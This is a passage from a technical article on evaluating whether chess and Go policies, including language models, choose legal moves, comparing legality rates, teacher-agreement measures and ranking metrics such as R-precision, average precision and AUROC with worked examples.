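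A list of legal moves can also change how well a model plays. GPT-4.1 solved 7.2% of 1,008 chess puzzles with a list and 15.9% without one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14.0% with a list and 19.9% without. Liu and colleagues observed that some models tended to answer at once when given a list, but compared candidate moves when they weren't. DeepSeek-V3, however, did better with a list, solving 3.3% rather than 1.6%. Because a list is part of the input, it can change which legal move the model chooses, so it isn't equivalent to masking.

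### Showing the board or only the history

On the same 1,000 positions and without a list, o3's legality rate fell from 98.0% to 86.9% when it was given the game history instead of the board. The rate fell much further for two other reasoning models, from 82.5% to 44.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 90.7% to 43.6% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking. Liu and colleagues also asked these two models to write out the board after each of 100 game histories. DeepSeek-R1 got five right and Doubao got one, so much of their drop in legality probably came from losing track of the pieces.

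Some models without a separate reasoning stage did better with the history alone. Qwen3-235B rose from 64.2% to 75.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 68.4% to 77.3%. Liu and colleagues found that without a list, Qwen, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, which may explain Qwen's rise. In one example, GPT-4.1 had just moved a bishop to h3 and then moved the same bishop again. The last few lines of the conversation show where such a piece stands, so the model can often find a legal move for it without tracking the rest of the board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to Liu and colleagues to work out the position, so its higher rate may reflect actual tracking of the board.

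When the prompt already included the board, adding the recent moves in the notation used in published game records raised GPT-4.1's legality rate from 68.4% to 75.4%. Adding them as pairs of squares raised it only to 70.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on more games in the first notation.

### Retries and forfeits

After an unreadable or illegal answer, Liu and colleagues told the model that it had failed and let it try again, up to five times. If every attempt failed, the model forfeited the game. They calculated their percentages over attempts, so one difficult position can count six times. Suppose a model moves legally at the first attempt in 19 positions and fails all six attempts in the twentieth. Its first attempt was legal in 95% of positions, but only 19 of its 25 attempts, or 76%, were legal.

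Something similar probably lowered the 69.3% for Qwen3-8B-Chess. Without a list it played 16 games. It forfeited nine of them after six moves on average and won the other seven when its opponents forfeited, after 15 moves on average. It therefore made about 159 legal moves, which at 69.3% implies about 70 illegal attempts. If each forfeit used six attempts, 54 of the 70 came from the nine positions where it forfeited. The other 16 came from at most 16 positions, so its first answer was illegal in at most 25 of the roughly 168 positions it faced and legal in at least 85%. This rough estimate is close to the 87.6% that the same model scored on separate positions.

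All 16 games ended in a forfeit, so the results show which model failed first but little about which played better chess. Forfeits ended 31.1% of the games that Liu and colleagues ran. A program that picked legal moves at random won 91 games, 87 of them by forfeit, and was rated above several language models. A rating from such games depends on playing strength, knowledge of the rules and the ability to follow a format.

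In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains neither the board nor the legal moves, but the model can request either before it moves. It loses if it hasn't moved after ten turns of conversation, or if it makes three invalid attempts within one turn. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. On average, 15 reasoning models lost 24.4% of their games through such errors, and 29 other models lost 71.9%. Any model could request the legal moves, so these figures mainly measure whether the models could use the interface. Qwen2.5-Max lost no games through such errors, but it drew 96.7% of its games and won none.

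DeepSeek-R1's forfeit rate varied greatly with the test procedure. When Liu and colleagues listed the legal moves in the prompt, it forfeited none of its 54 games, although 32.2% of its attempts failed, nearly all because they were unreadable. When Kolasani and colleagues tested it, it lost 60% of its games through errors in following instructions. The two interfaces differ in many ways, but the number of attempts allowed per move could alone produce a gap this large. If each attempt independently has a 32.2% chance of failing, a model forfeits about 5% of 50-move games with six attempts per move and about 82% with three.

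*SPIN-Bench* lists the legal moves in its prompt, so the share of games lost through illegal moves and the number of illegal moves per turn mostly measure whether a model can choose from a list. Together, the two rates can still separate occasional slips from persistent failures. Suppose two models each make ten illegal attempts over 40 turns. One makes a single illegal attempt in each of ten turns and corrects it at once, so it never loses a game this way. The other plays 39 turns without an error, then repeats the same illegal move until it forfeits. Both average 0.25 illegal moves per turn, but the share of games lost is 0% for the first and 100% for the second. Neither rate measures how often the first answer in a turn was legal, which is the figure closest to the legality rate of an ordinary policy.

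### Recognising impossible positions

A model that knows the rules should also recognize positions that break them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings, no black king, or a white pawn on the first rank. They prompted each model to check the position and, if it was illegal, to return an empty value instead of an evaluation. The answers date from late November 2025.

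| Model | Impossible positions rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% |

Failed calls affect this count too. Kimi's service returned no usable answer for 41 positions, and Kimi rejected 80.6% of those it did answer.

A model that rejected every position would score 100% on this test, so the rejection rate means little without the rejection rate for legal positions. In another part of the study, Hu and colleagues removed the pawns from legal boards and rotated them by 180 degrees, which keeps the boards legal. The six models returned an empty value for 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated boards, compared with 355 of the 3,000 originals. In 1,324 of the 1,367 cases the model described the board as illegal or impossible, and in 818 it gave as a reason that one side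 had more than one king. Every board had exactly one king of each colour, so in those 818 cases the model had misread the position before applying any rules.

The results on legal boards affect how some of the rejection rates should be interpreted. Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 55.6% of the impossible positions, but it also declined to evaluate at least one board in 387 of the 500 pairs of legal boards, each an original and its rotation, so its rejections are weak evidence that it could tell impossible positions from legal ones. GPT-5.1 rejected 90.0% of the impossible positions and gave ordinary evaluations to both boards in 366 of the pairs, which is better evidence that it could tell them apart. However, its two evaluations differed by more than the value of three pawns in 352 of those 366 pairs, although rotation should not change the value.

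## Agreement with a teacher

A legality rate requires only a program that knows the rules. Researchers who train a policy by imitation more often report how frequently it picks the same move as its teacher. If t(s) is the teacher's move in position s, the top-1 agreement over N test positions is:

A₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmax_a M(a|sᵢ) = t(sᵢ)]

In the ten-action position, the policy's top move is A and the teacher plays B, so the position adds nothing to the sum. *UniMaia* (2026), a study of human-like chess policies, also uses expected accuracy, which is the probability the policy gives to the teacher's move. In this position, that probability is 0.20.

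Top-k agreement is more lenient, but the term refers to two different measures. Mészáros and colleagues check whether the policy's top move is among the k moves that Stockfish rates highest. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead check whether a human expert's move is among the k that their network rates highest. With k = 10, the expert's move was included 94% of the time. In the ten-action position, B is the policy's second choice, so the policy succeeds at k = 2 on the Go measure. On the chess measure, it succeeds at k = 2 only if the teacher ranks A among its top two moves.

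### What agreement implies about legality

Suppose the teacher always moves legally, so that t(s) ∈ W(s) in every test position. Whenever the policy's top move equals t(s), that move is also in W(s). Every position with agreement is therefore a position with a legal top move, and it follows that:

L_top ≥ A₁

The chess version of top-k agreement is also a lower bound on the legality rate, because Stockfish lists only legal moves. The bound gets tighter as k grows, and once k reaches the number of legal moves, the teacher's list contains every legal move and top-k agreement equals the legality rate. The Go version gives no such bound for k above 1. A policy that ranked an illegal move first and the teacher's move second in every position would have a top-2 agreement of 100% and a legality rate of 0%.

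The bound also fails if a rule checker masks illegal moves before the policy chooses. One network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to estimate the value of each legal move agreed with Stockfish in 63.0% of positions, but it chose only among legal moves. Without the mask, such a network's top-ranked action was legal on 0.5% of test boards.

Even for unmasked policies the bound is often loose, so low agreement is not evidence of illegal play, though high agreement is still evidence of legal play. If a policy did in every position what it does in the ten-action position, it would always move legally and never agree with the teacher. The chess policy of Mészáros and colleagues agreed with its teacher on 56.3% of ordinary test boards, which guarantees only that at least 56.3% of its moves there were legal, but all of them were.

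### The ceiling

Even a perfect imitator may not reach 100% agreement. Mészáros and colleagues trained their policy on stored moves from Stockfish 16 but tested it against Stockfish 17, searching to a depth of 20. When they compared the two teachers on 100 ordinary test boards, Stockfish 17 picked the stored move on only 63. A policy that reproduced the stored moves exactly would therefore score about 63%, so the 56.3% should be compared with that figure.

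A sample of 100 boards leaves this ceiling uncertain. The Wilson interval for 63 in 100 runs from 53% to 72%, so the policy may have been about 16 points short of a perfect copy or not short at all. A policy could also exceed the ceiling if it smoothed out arbitrary choices in the stored moves and so agreed with the newer engine more often than they do.

Many of those choices were probably arbitrary. Ruoss and colleagues, who made the stored labels, picked any one of the moves that tied for best, and they gave every forced checkmate the same value however long it took. Searching deeper didn't increase the two teachers' agreement much. At depth 30, Stockfish 17 matched 64 of the 100 labels.

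Puzzles are different because Lichess selects them so that one move is clearly better than the rest. On 1,000 puzzles with unusual combinations of pieces, Stockfish 17 found the first move of the published solution 99.2% of the time, and the policy matched Stockfish 67.7% of the time. The policy matched Stockfish more often on these puzzles than on ordinary boards, but it was about 31 points below the ceiling on the puzzles and only about 7 points below it on ordinary boards.

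The agreement rate also depends on the teacher's settings. On 100 ordinary boards, the same policy agreed with Stockfish 17 on 42 when the engine searched to depth 10, on 57 at depth 20 and on 53 at depth 30. An agreement rate means little unless it is reported with the engine's version and search limit.

When the teachers are people, agreement is limited because different players choose different moves in the same position. Let T(a|s) be the share of players who would choose move a in position s. No policy that sees only s can expect an agreement above the average of max_a T(a|s) over positions. If 50% of players choose one move, 30% another and 20% a third, a policy that always predicts the most popular move scores 50%. A policy that samples moves in the same proportions as the players imitates them more faithfully, but its expected score is only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%.

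Actual predictions of human moves are in a similar range. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, nine networks that each learned from players in a narrow band of ratings. Zhang and colleagues later compared Maia with Allie on 884,049 positions from Lichess games, excluding opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

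| Model | Agreement with the human's move |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the players' rating | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The last row comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which used the same positions. *Chessformer* suggests that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players because they are inconsistent. If this is right, better models will raise accuracy mainly for strong players, where Maia-3 made its largest gains.

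### The floor

A policy can also agree with its teacher by luck. If a position has R legal moves, a player who picks one at random matches the teacher's move with probability 1/R and lands in the teacher's top k with probability min(k, R)/R. The chance rate for a test set is the average of these probabilities over its positions. For top-1 agreement, this can be much higher than 1 divided by the average number of legal moves. For example, two positions with 2 and 58 legal moves average 30 moves, which would give 3.3%, but the actual chance rate is about 26%.

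The results of Mészáros and colleagues look quite different beside such rates:

| Boards | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test boards | 56.3% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 70.5% | 87.2% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 22.7% | 52.2% | 66.4% | 88.8% |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 30.5% | 39.5% | 37.1% | 43.1% |
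| Crowded with knights and rooks | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| *Random legal player, 30 legal moves* | 3.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| *Random legal player, 20 legal moves* | 5.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The policy's 88.8% top-ten agreement with Stockfish in the shuffled starting positions is less impressive than it seems, because only pawns and knights can move there, and Mészáros and colleagues count at most 20 legal moves. Choosing legal moves at random would therefore give about 50% agreement. Stockfish and the policy also rarely advance a pawn by a single square at the start, which leaves about 12 plausible moves (eight double pawn steps and four knight moves). If Stockfish's ten best all came from these 12, a random choice among the 12 would succeed 83% of the time, only slightly less often than the policy did.

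Top-1 agreement is more informative in these positions, since the policy's 22.7% is well above a random player's 5%. But a program that always moved the pawn from d2 to d4 would also beat a random player, scoring 15.6%, because that move was Stockfish's first choice in 150 of the 959 positions. The policy moved either that pawn or its neighbour on c2 two squares forward in 695 of the positions, so a good part of its agreement may come from a habit of playing these moves.

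In the row for boards with extra pieces, agreement drops from 39.5% for the top three moves to 37.1% for the top five. Agreement couldn't fall as k grows if every k used the same boards and the same ranking. But Mészáros and colleagues left out boards with fewer than k legal moves, so the first figure covers 819 boards and the second 653. They also ran a separate search for each k, so a move in one list may be missing from a longer one.

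Agreement and legality rates differ most clearly on the boards crowded with knights and rooks, where 90.2% of the policy's moves were legal but only 2.0% were Stockfish's first choice. Each board has a king for each side, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights, with White to move. By a rough count, White has 65 to 70 legal moves on average, so a random legal player would pick Stockfish's first choice about 1.5% of the time and one of its top ten moves about 15% of the time. The policy's choices were hardly closer to Stockfish's than random legal moves would have been. The policy's moves weren't necessarily bad, because White is so far ahead on these boards that many moves probably win.

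### Agreement and playing strength

A higher agreement rate doesn't bring a predictable gain in playing strength. In an early example from Go, the network of Maddison and colleagues predicted 55.2% of human moves. It won 11.0% of its games against Pachi and 12.5% against Fuego, two open-source programs that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. Tian and Zhu (2016), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, raised the accuracy by about two points, to 57.1%, and their best program won 72.6% and 89.7% of its games against the same opponents, more than six times the earlier win rates.

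The comparison is confounded because that program had also learned from professional games and was trained to predict three moves ahead instead of one. But even Tian and Zhu's simplest program, which predicted one move and learned from the same collection of games as the earlier network, won 27.3% and 56.7%. They point out that a network may predict most routine moves correctly and still miss the one or two that decide the game. Top-1 agreement weights every position equally.

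Within a single design, agreement and strength can rise together. As Maddison and colleagues enlarged their network, its accuracy at predicting expert moves rose from 37.5% to 55.2%, and its win rate against another program, GnuGo, rose from 3.4% to 97.2%. The relation was weaker across designs. Another team's network predicted only 44.4% of moves but beat GnuGo in 86% of games, while one of Maddison and colleagues' smaller networks predicted 48.0% and won 61.8%. Huang, a strong amateur, matched the experts' moves about 52% of the time, less often than the best network, but beat GnuGo in every game.

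Results in chess are similar. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network to evaluate positions and another to imitate Stockfish's choices. The first agreed with Stockfish on 58.5% of test boards and the second on 56.7%, but the first was 257 points stronger on the Elo scale of playing strength, which corresponds to scoring about 81% against the second. Both networks chose only among legal moves, so illegal moves can't explain the gap. Monroe and colleagues compared two small networks trained on the games of another engine, Leela Chess Zero. These networks differed by 1.9 percentage points in agreement and by only 83 Elo points in strength, which corresponds to a score of about 62%. The difference in strength was about three times as large in the first experiment as in the second, although the differences in agreement were nearly the same.

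### Imitation, move quality and the rules

Agreement is the right measure when the aim is to predict or copy a particular teacher. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ask "What move will a human play?", and a strong legal move is a wrong answer to that question if the human played something else. But a program may often agree with people without playing like them. The strongest version of Stockfish they tested predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than weakened versions did, presumably because people often find good moves too. Agreement can also be too coarse to measure personal style. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training on individual players' games raised average agreement by only 0.5%, and warns against relying on move accuracy to judge agents meant to copy a style.

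Agreement can provide some evidence about whether a policy has learned rare rules. Zhang and colleagues found that when the human captured *en passant*, Allie's top move was the same capture 70.4% of the time. The figure was 74.3% for castling and 86.9% for pawn promotion, so Allie treats these special moves as possible. When its top move was different, it may have preferred another legal move, so the disagreements don't show that it had failed to learn the rule. The agreement rates also don't show whether Allie tries to capture *en passant* when the rules forbid it.

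Engine-based measures of move quality avoid the problem of several good moves, but they don't test the rules either. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, asked language models for a chess move without listing the legal ones and scored each legal answer by its rank among the legal moves. If an engine ranks the chosen move r-th out of R, the score is:

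q = (R − r) / (R − 1)

The best move scores 1, the worst scores 0, and a player choosing legal moves at random averages 0.5. Illegal answers have no rank, so the average excludes them. A model that gave a legal move in only 10 of 100 positions, but found the best one each time, would therefore have a perfect quality score. Dionisopoulos and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting the share of legal moves separately.

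Ruoss and colleagues compare whole rankings with Kendall's τ, roughly the share of move pairs that the network and Stockfish put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also include only legal moves. The network with 63.0% agreement had an average τ of 0.259, while the one trained to imitate Stockfish's choices had 0.116. Yet the kind of network that ranked legal moves better could hardly tell them from illegal ones. Without a mask, networks of that kind moved legally on 0.5% of test boards, while networks trained to imitate Stockfish's choices did so on 99.5%.

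## Ranking legal moves above illegal ones

Teacher agreement and the legality rate of the top move both depend only on the action that a policy ranks first. The order of the other actions shows whether the policy distinguishes legal moves from illegal ones more generally. People who test search engines similarly measure how well the engine ranks relevant documents above the rest. In a game position, the legal moves correspond to the relevant documents, and the policy's scores determine the ranking.

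The test needs meaningful scores for illegal moves. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) compares a network's preferences among chess moves with Stockfish's, but it scores only the legal moves in each position, so its rankings can't show whether the network knows the rules. Ruoss and colleagues explain that one type of network they trained is also unsuitable, because training never adjusted its value estimates for illegal moves and their ranks are therefore meaningless. Networks that learn to imitate a teacher's choices don't have this problem, because their training also pushes down the probabilities of illegal moves.

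### Precision and recall down the list

Let V be the number of actions in the vocabulary and R the number of legal ones in the position. The examiner sorts the actions from the highest score to the lowest and counts h(k), the number of legal actions among the first k. Then:

precision at k: P(k) = h(k) / k

recall at k: C(k) = h(k) / R

Precision is the share of the first k actions that are legal, and recall is the share of the legal actions that have already appeared. In the ten-action position, V = 10 and R = 4:

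| Rank | Action | Legal? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | C | no | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 4 | D | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | E | no | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 6 | F | yes | 0.667 | 1 |
| 7–10 | G, H, I, J | no | falls to 0.4 | 1 |

The precision-recall curve plots these pairs as k grows. The points where a legal action appears, written as (recall, precision), are (0.25, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0.667).

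R-precision reduces the curve to the single point at k = R:

R-precision = P(R) = h(R) / R

Three of the top four actions are legal, so R-precision is 0.75. Precision and recall are always equal at rank R, the number of legal moves, because both divide by R.

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where a legal action appears:

AP = (1/R) Σ P(k), summing over every rank k that holds a legal action

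Here it is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.667) / 4 = 0.854.

AUROC compares every legal action with every illegal one. If z is the policy's score, then:

AUROC = [1 / (R(V − R))] Σ_{a legal} Σ_{b illegal} ( 1[z_a > z_b] + ½ · 1[z_a = z_b] )

The example has four legal and six illegal actions, which make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six illegal actions, D outscores five and F outscores four, which gives 21/24 = 0.875. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of illegal actions already listed. This area equals the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, a standard way of comparing two groups by rank (Davis and Goadrich, 2006, *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*).

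All three metrics equal 1 exactly when every legal action outscores every illegal one, the property of separation. A random order gives an average R-precision of R/V, or 0.4 here, and an average AUROC of 0.5. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the share of positives, which here is also R/V, as the chance level for the area under the precision-recall curve. That is accurate for long lists, but random orders of these ten actions have a mean average precision of 0.53, because a legal action ranked first by luck raises the score considerably. The policy's average precision of 0.854 is therefore less impressive than a comparison with 0.4 would suggest.

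These three measures use only the order of the actions, so changing the temperature changes the probability of an illegal move but not the measures. A policy can therefore rank every legal move above every illegal one and still play many illegal moves when it samples. Suppose it gives each of 30 legal chess moves a probability of 0.02 and spreads the remaining 0.40 evenly over the other 1,938 moves in the vocabulary. Each illegal move gets about 0.0002, so all three measures equal 1, but sampling picks an illegal move 40% of the time.

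Average precision needs a convention for ordering legal and illegal moves with tied scores. The tied actions G to J are all illegal, so their order doesn't matter. If F tied with them, its rank could be anywhere from 6 to 10, and the average precision could fall from 0.85 to as low as 0.79. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe three treatments: counting the positives first, counting the negatives first, or taking the average. Counting legal moves first inflates the policy's score. Ties are most likely if the examiner stores rounded probabilities, because hundreds of unlikely moves may then share a value of zero. Ranking by the raw scores avoids most ties.

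### Thirty legal moves among 1,968

Legal moves are so rare in the chess vocabulary that AUROC can be very high for a useless policy. Suppose that a position has 30 legal moves, and that a policy ranks 30 illegal moves first, then the 30 legal ones, then the other 1,908 illegal ones. Its top move is illegal, and so is everything else in its top 30, so its R-precision is 0. But each legal move outscores 1,908 of the 1,938 illegal moves:

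AUROC = 1,908 / 1,938 ≈ 0.985

The i-th legal move comes at rank 30 + i, where the precision is i / (30 + i):

AP = (1/30) Σ_{i=1}^{30} i / (30 + i) ≈ 0.315

An average precision of 0.315 is far above chance, which is about 0.015 if estimated by the share of legal moves (the exact mean over random orders is 0.019). The high score is fair because the policy ranks all the legal moves in the top 3% of its list, but under greedy choice it would never play one. The precision-recall curve shows this fault clearly, because precision is 0.03 at the first legal move and rises to 0.5 at the last, whereas a good ranking starts with high precision. *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure* calls a rising curve a sign of "perverse retrieval".

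Two more policies show how differently the measures score mistakes. One ranks a single illegal move first, followed by all 30 legal moves. The other ranks 29 legal moves first but puts the thirtieth, perhaps an *en passant* capture, last.

| Ranking of the 1,968 moves | Top move | R-precision | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 illegal moves, then the legal ones | illegal | 0 | 0.315 | 0.985 |
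| One illegal move, then the legal ones | illegal | 0.967 | 0.899 | 0.9995 |
| 29 legal moves first, one legal move last | legal | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Random order (average) | legal 1.5% of the time | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.5 |

Only the policy in the third row always moves legally under greedy choice, but its AUROC is lower than those of the two policies that never move legally. It does have the highest average precision. However, a policy can have an average precision of 0.899 and still rank an illegal move first in every position, so an examiner who reports a ranking measure should also report the top-move legality rate.

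AUROC is so high in chess partly because most illegal moves are easy to reject. In the starting position, 500 of the 1,968 moves begin on a square that holds a white piece, and 20 of those 500 are legal. Suppose a policy has learned only that White must move a white piece, so it gives those 500 moves one score and all the others a lower one. Each legal move then outscores 1,468 illegal moves and ties with 480, for an AUROC of 0.877. This is about the same as in the ten-action example, but the policy's chosen move would be illegal 96% of the time, and its average precision would be about 0.05.

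### The dispute over the two areas

Statisticians have argued for two decades about whether to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, to AUROC when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich gave an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, an imbalance close to that of chess. One ranking, which put more than half the positives near the top, had an AUROC of 0.813 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.514. The other had a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.038. Davis and Goadrich also proved that if one ranking's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, so is its precision-recall curve, and vice versa. The two areas can therefore rank two policies differently only if the policies' curves cross.

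Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people misread ROC plots when positives are rare. In their example, a classifier finds 60% of the positives and wrongly accepts 40% of the negatives. Its precision is 0.6 with ten of each and 0.33 with five positives and 15 negatives, but its point on the ROC plot is the same in both cases. With 30 legal chess moves and 1,938 illegal ones, a classifier with the same rates would accept 18 legal moves and about 775 illegal ones, a precision of 2.3%.

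McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that rarity should decide the choice. For a legal move with score t, let F(t) be the share of illegal moves that score above t, and G(t) the share of all moves that do. In the terms of this problem, their first theorem is:

AUROC = 1 − mean of F(t)

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − R/V) × mean of F(t)/G(t)

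Both formulas average over the legal moves and differ mainly in the division by G(t). G(t) is small near the top of the list, so dividing by it makes illegal moves there count for much more. In the example with 30 illegal moves on top, AUROC is high because F(t) is 1.5% for every legal move. But G(t) is also small, at 1.5% to 3%, so F(t)/G(t) is between about 0.5 and 1.

McDermott and colleagues call it a mistake when a negative ranks directly above a positive. Correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but correcting one higher in the list raises average precision more. The ten-action position has two mistakes, C above D and E above F. Swapping either pair raises AUROC by 0.042. Swapping C and D raises average precision by 0.063, while swapping E and F raises it by 0.033.

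They conclude that the right choice depends on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them, and the precision-recall area for tasks such as information retrieval, where false positives near the top are harmful. They found 424 papers that preferred the precision-recall area because of class imbalance, 167 of them without a citation. The others cited Davis and Goadrich 144 times, although those two authors claim only that the curve is more informative, not that its area is the better summary.

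Papers still disagree about whether AUROC is misleading when classes are imbalanced. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) says that the precision-recall area tends to be lower than AUROC under imbalance because it measures something else, not because AUROC overestimates performance. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be deceptive when the imbalance is severe.

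For a policy that has to choose a move, mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most, so average precision or R-precision is the better summary. AUROC is better for measuring how far down a legal move has fallen. If 29 legal moves come first and the thirtieth drops from rank 100 to rank 1,968, AUROC falls by 0.032 and average precision by 0.009. R-precision doesn't change, because the move was already outside the top 30.

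Interpolating with straight lines can also distort the area under the precision-recall curve. In the ten-action example, joining the four points this way, starting from a precision of 1, gives an area of 0.896 instead of the average precision of 0.854. Davis and Goadrich show that straight lines overstate the area because precision doesn't change linearly with recall. In their extreme example, a dataset of 433 positives and 56,164 negatives has one known point, at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while the correct calculation gives 0.031. The same problem can arise with a game policy if its interface returns only the few most probable moves. Average precision needs no interpolation when scores are available for the whole vocabulary.

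### One position at a time or all together

There are two main ways to calculate the measure over a test set. One is to calculate it for each position and take the mean. The other is to pool all position-action pairs into a single list, sort it by probability, and calculate the measure once.

Pooling compares probabilities across positions, which can penalise a policy that ranks perfectly within each one. Suppose one position has a single legal move with probability 0.90 and an illegal move with 0.05, while another has 25 legal moves with 0.039 each. Every other illegal move in the two positions has at most 0.01. Every legal move outscores every illegal one in its own position, so average precision is 1 in both. In the pooled list, the illegal move with 0.05 ranks above the 25 legal moves from the second position, and average precision drops to 0.91. The policy has made no mistake about the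 rules; those 25 moves score lower because they have to share the probability.

The pooled measure instead tests whether one cut-off divides legal from illegal moves in every position. That cut-off resembles the fixed threshold ε in the definition of completeness and has the same weakness. The mean over positions is the right measure of separation.

Pooling also gives more weight to positions with many legal moves. McDermott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, correcting a mistake in a group with many positives raises the pooled precision-recall area more than correcting one in a group with few. In a simulation, they repeatedly adjusted rankings to increase this area across two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. The group with more positives gained more, and under one procedure the other group's AUROC fell. The proof assumes the scores in the group with few positives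 are accurate probabilities of being positive. A policy's scores are probabilities of playing a move, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The concern is still reasonable, because check leaves few legal moves and causes many errors, and a pooled score may hide those errors.

Forced positions, those with only one legal move, can distort a mean taken over positions. In a forced position, R-precision is 1 if the legal move ranks first and 0 otherwise, whereas in a position with 40 legal moves, one illegal move in the top 40 lowers it by only 0.025. If the legal move in a forced position ranks second, average precision is 0.5 and AUROC is 0.9995.

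Suppose a test has nine positions with 40 legal moves each, all with an R-precision of 0.85, and a tenth position with only one legal move. The mean R-precision is 0.865 if the policy ranks that move first and 0.765 if it ranks it second, so swapping two moves in one position changes the mean by ten percentage points.

A compromise is to keep each position's own R but divide the total number of legal moves found in the top R by the total number of legal moves. In the same test, this gives 307/361 or 306/361, both about 85%. But it gives the forced position almost no weight, even though a wrong move there is as illegal as any other illegal move. It is better to report the mean separately for positions with one, a few, and many legal moves. Recall is undefined for finished games, so the examiner has to leave them out.

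### Destinations for one chess piece

Toshniwal and colleagues used R-precision to test chess models that read only the game history. They trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture, about 85 million parameters, from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games. They took 1,000 opening portions, or prefixes, of 51 to 100 moves from 50,000 other games, and none of these prefixes appeared in training.

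Since these models output a move in two parts, a prompt can supply the starting square and ask for the destination. For a bishop with five legal destinations, R-precision is the share of the model's top five outputs that are legal. Toshniwal and colleagues ran this test on the piece the player actually moved and, separately, on another piece chosen at random from those with a legal move. They left out pawns because pawn moves are so limited.

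| Training games | Moved piece: top output legal | Moved piece: R-precision | Other piece: top output legal | Other piece: R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 57.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 80.6% | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 85.6% | 91.9% | 83.8% |

Toshniwal and colleagues estimate that a piece had about five legal destinations on average. Ranking the 77 vocabulary symbols at random would give an R-precision of about 6%, so the model's 85.6% shows that it had learned a great deal. With five legal destinations, one illegal square in the top five gives 80%, so the model's lists averaged a little less than one such error.

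For the piece that the player moved, more training games improved both the share of legal top outputs and R-precision but hardly changed the gap between them. The gap was 12.9 percentage points with the smallest training set and 12.1 with the largest, although illegal top outputs fell from 26.0% to 2.3%. Increasing the network from 12 layers to 24 didn't close the gap either, giving 98.2% legal top outputs and an R-precision of 87.4%. Toshniwal and colleagues expected this gap because the players in the training games chose moves with a purpose, so training didn't teach the model to rank pointless legal moves highly.

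Losing track of where a piece is probably explains little of the gap. Toshniwal and colleagues trained another version in which a letter for the type of piece appeared before some moves, so they could use a prompt such as "N" to test whether the network could name the square of a knight that can move. After training on 200,000 games, when the prompt gave the type of piece that the player moved, the network's top output was always legal and its R-precision was 100.0%. For other types, the figures were 99.6% and 99.5%. The same network's R-precision was only 86.1% for the destinations of the moved piece.

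R-precision is less informative in the starting-square test because most prompts had only one legal square. A random choice among the legal starting squares would have matched the player's choice 86.0% of the time. When only one square is legal, R-precision only measures whether the top output is legal, as it does in forced positions.

The plain model's legality rate fell from 97.7% for the piece that the player moved to 91.9% for other pieces, mainly because more moves left its own king in check. There were 12 such errors for moved pieces and 49 for the others. The mix of pieces explains part of this rise. The prompt named a king 130 times in the first test and 318 times in the second, and a king can easily step onto an attacked square. But the model also did worse in comparable situations:

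| Situation | Moved piece: errors | Other piece: errors |
|---|---|---|
| Not in check, king to move | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
| In check, king to move | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| In check, another piece to move | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| Not in check, another piece to move | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

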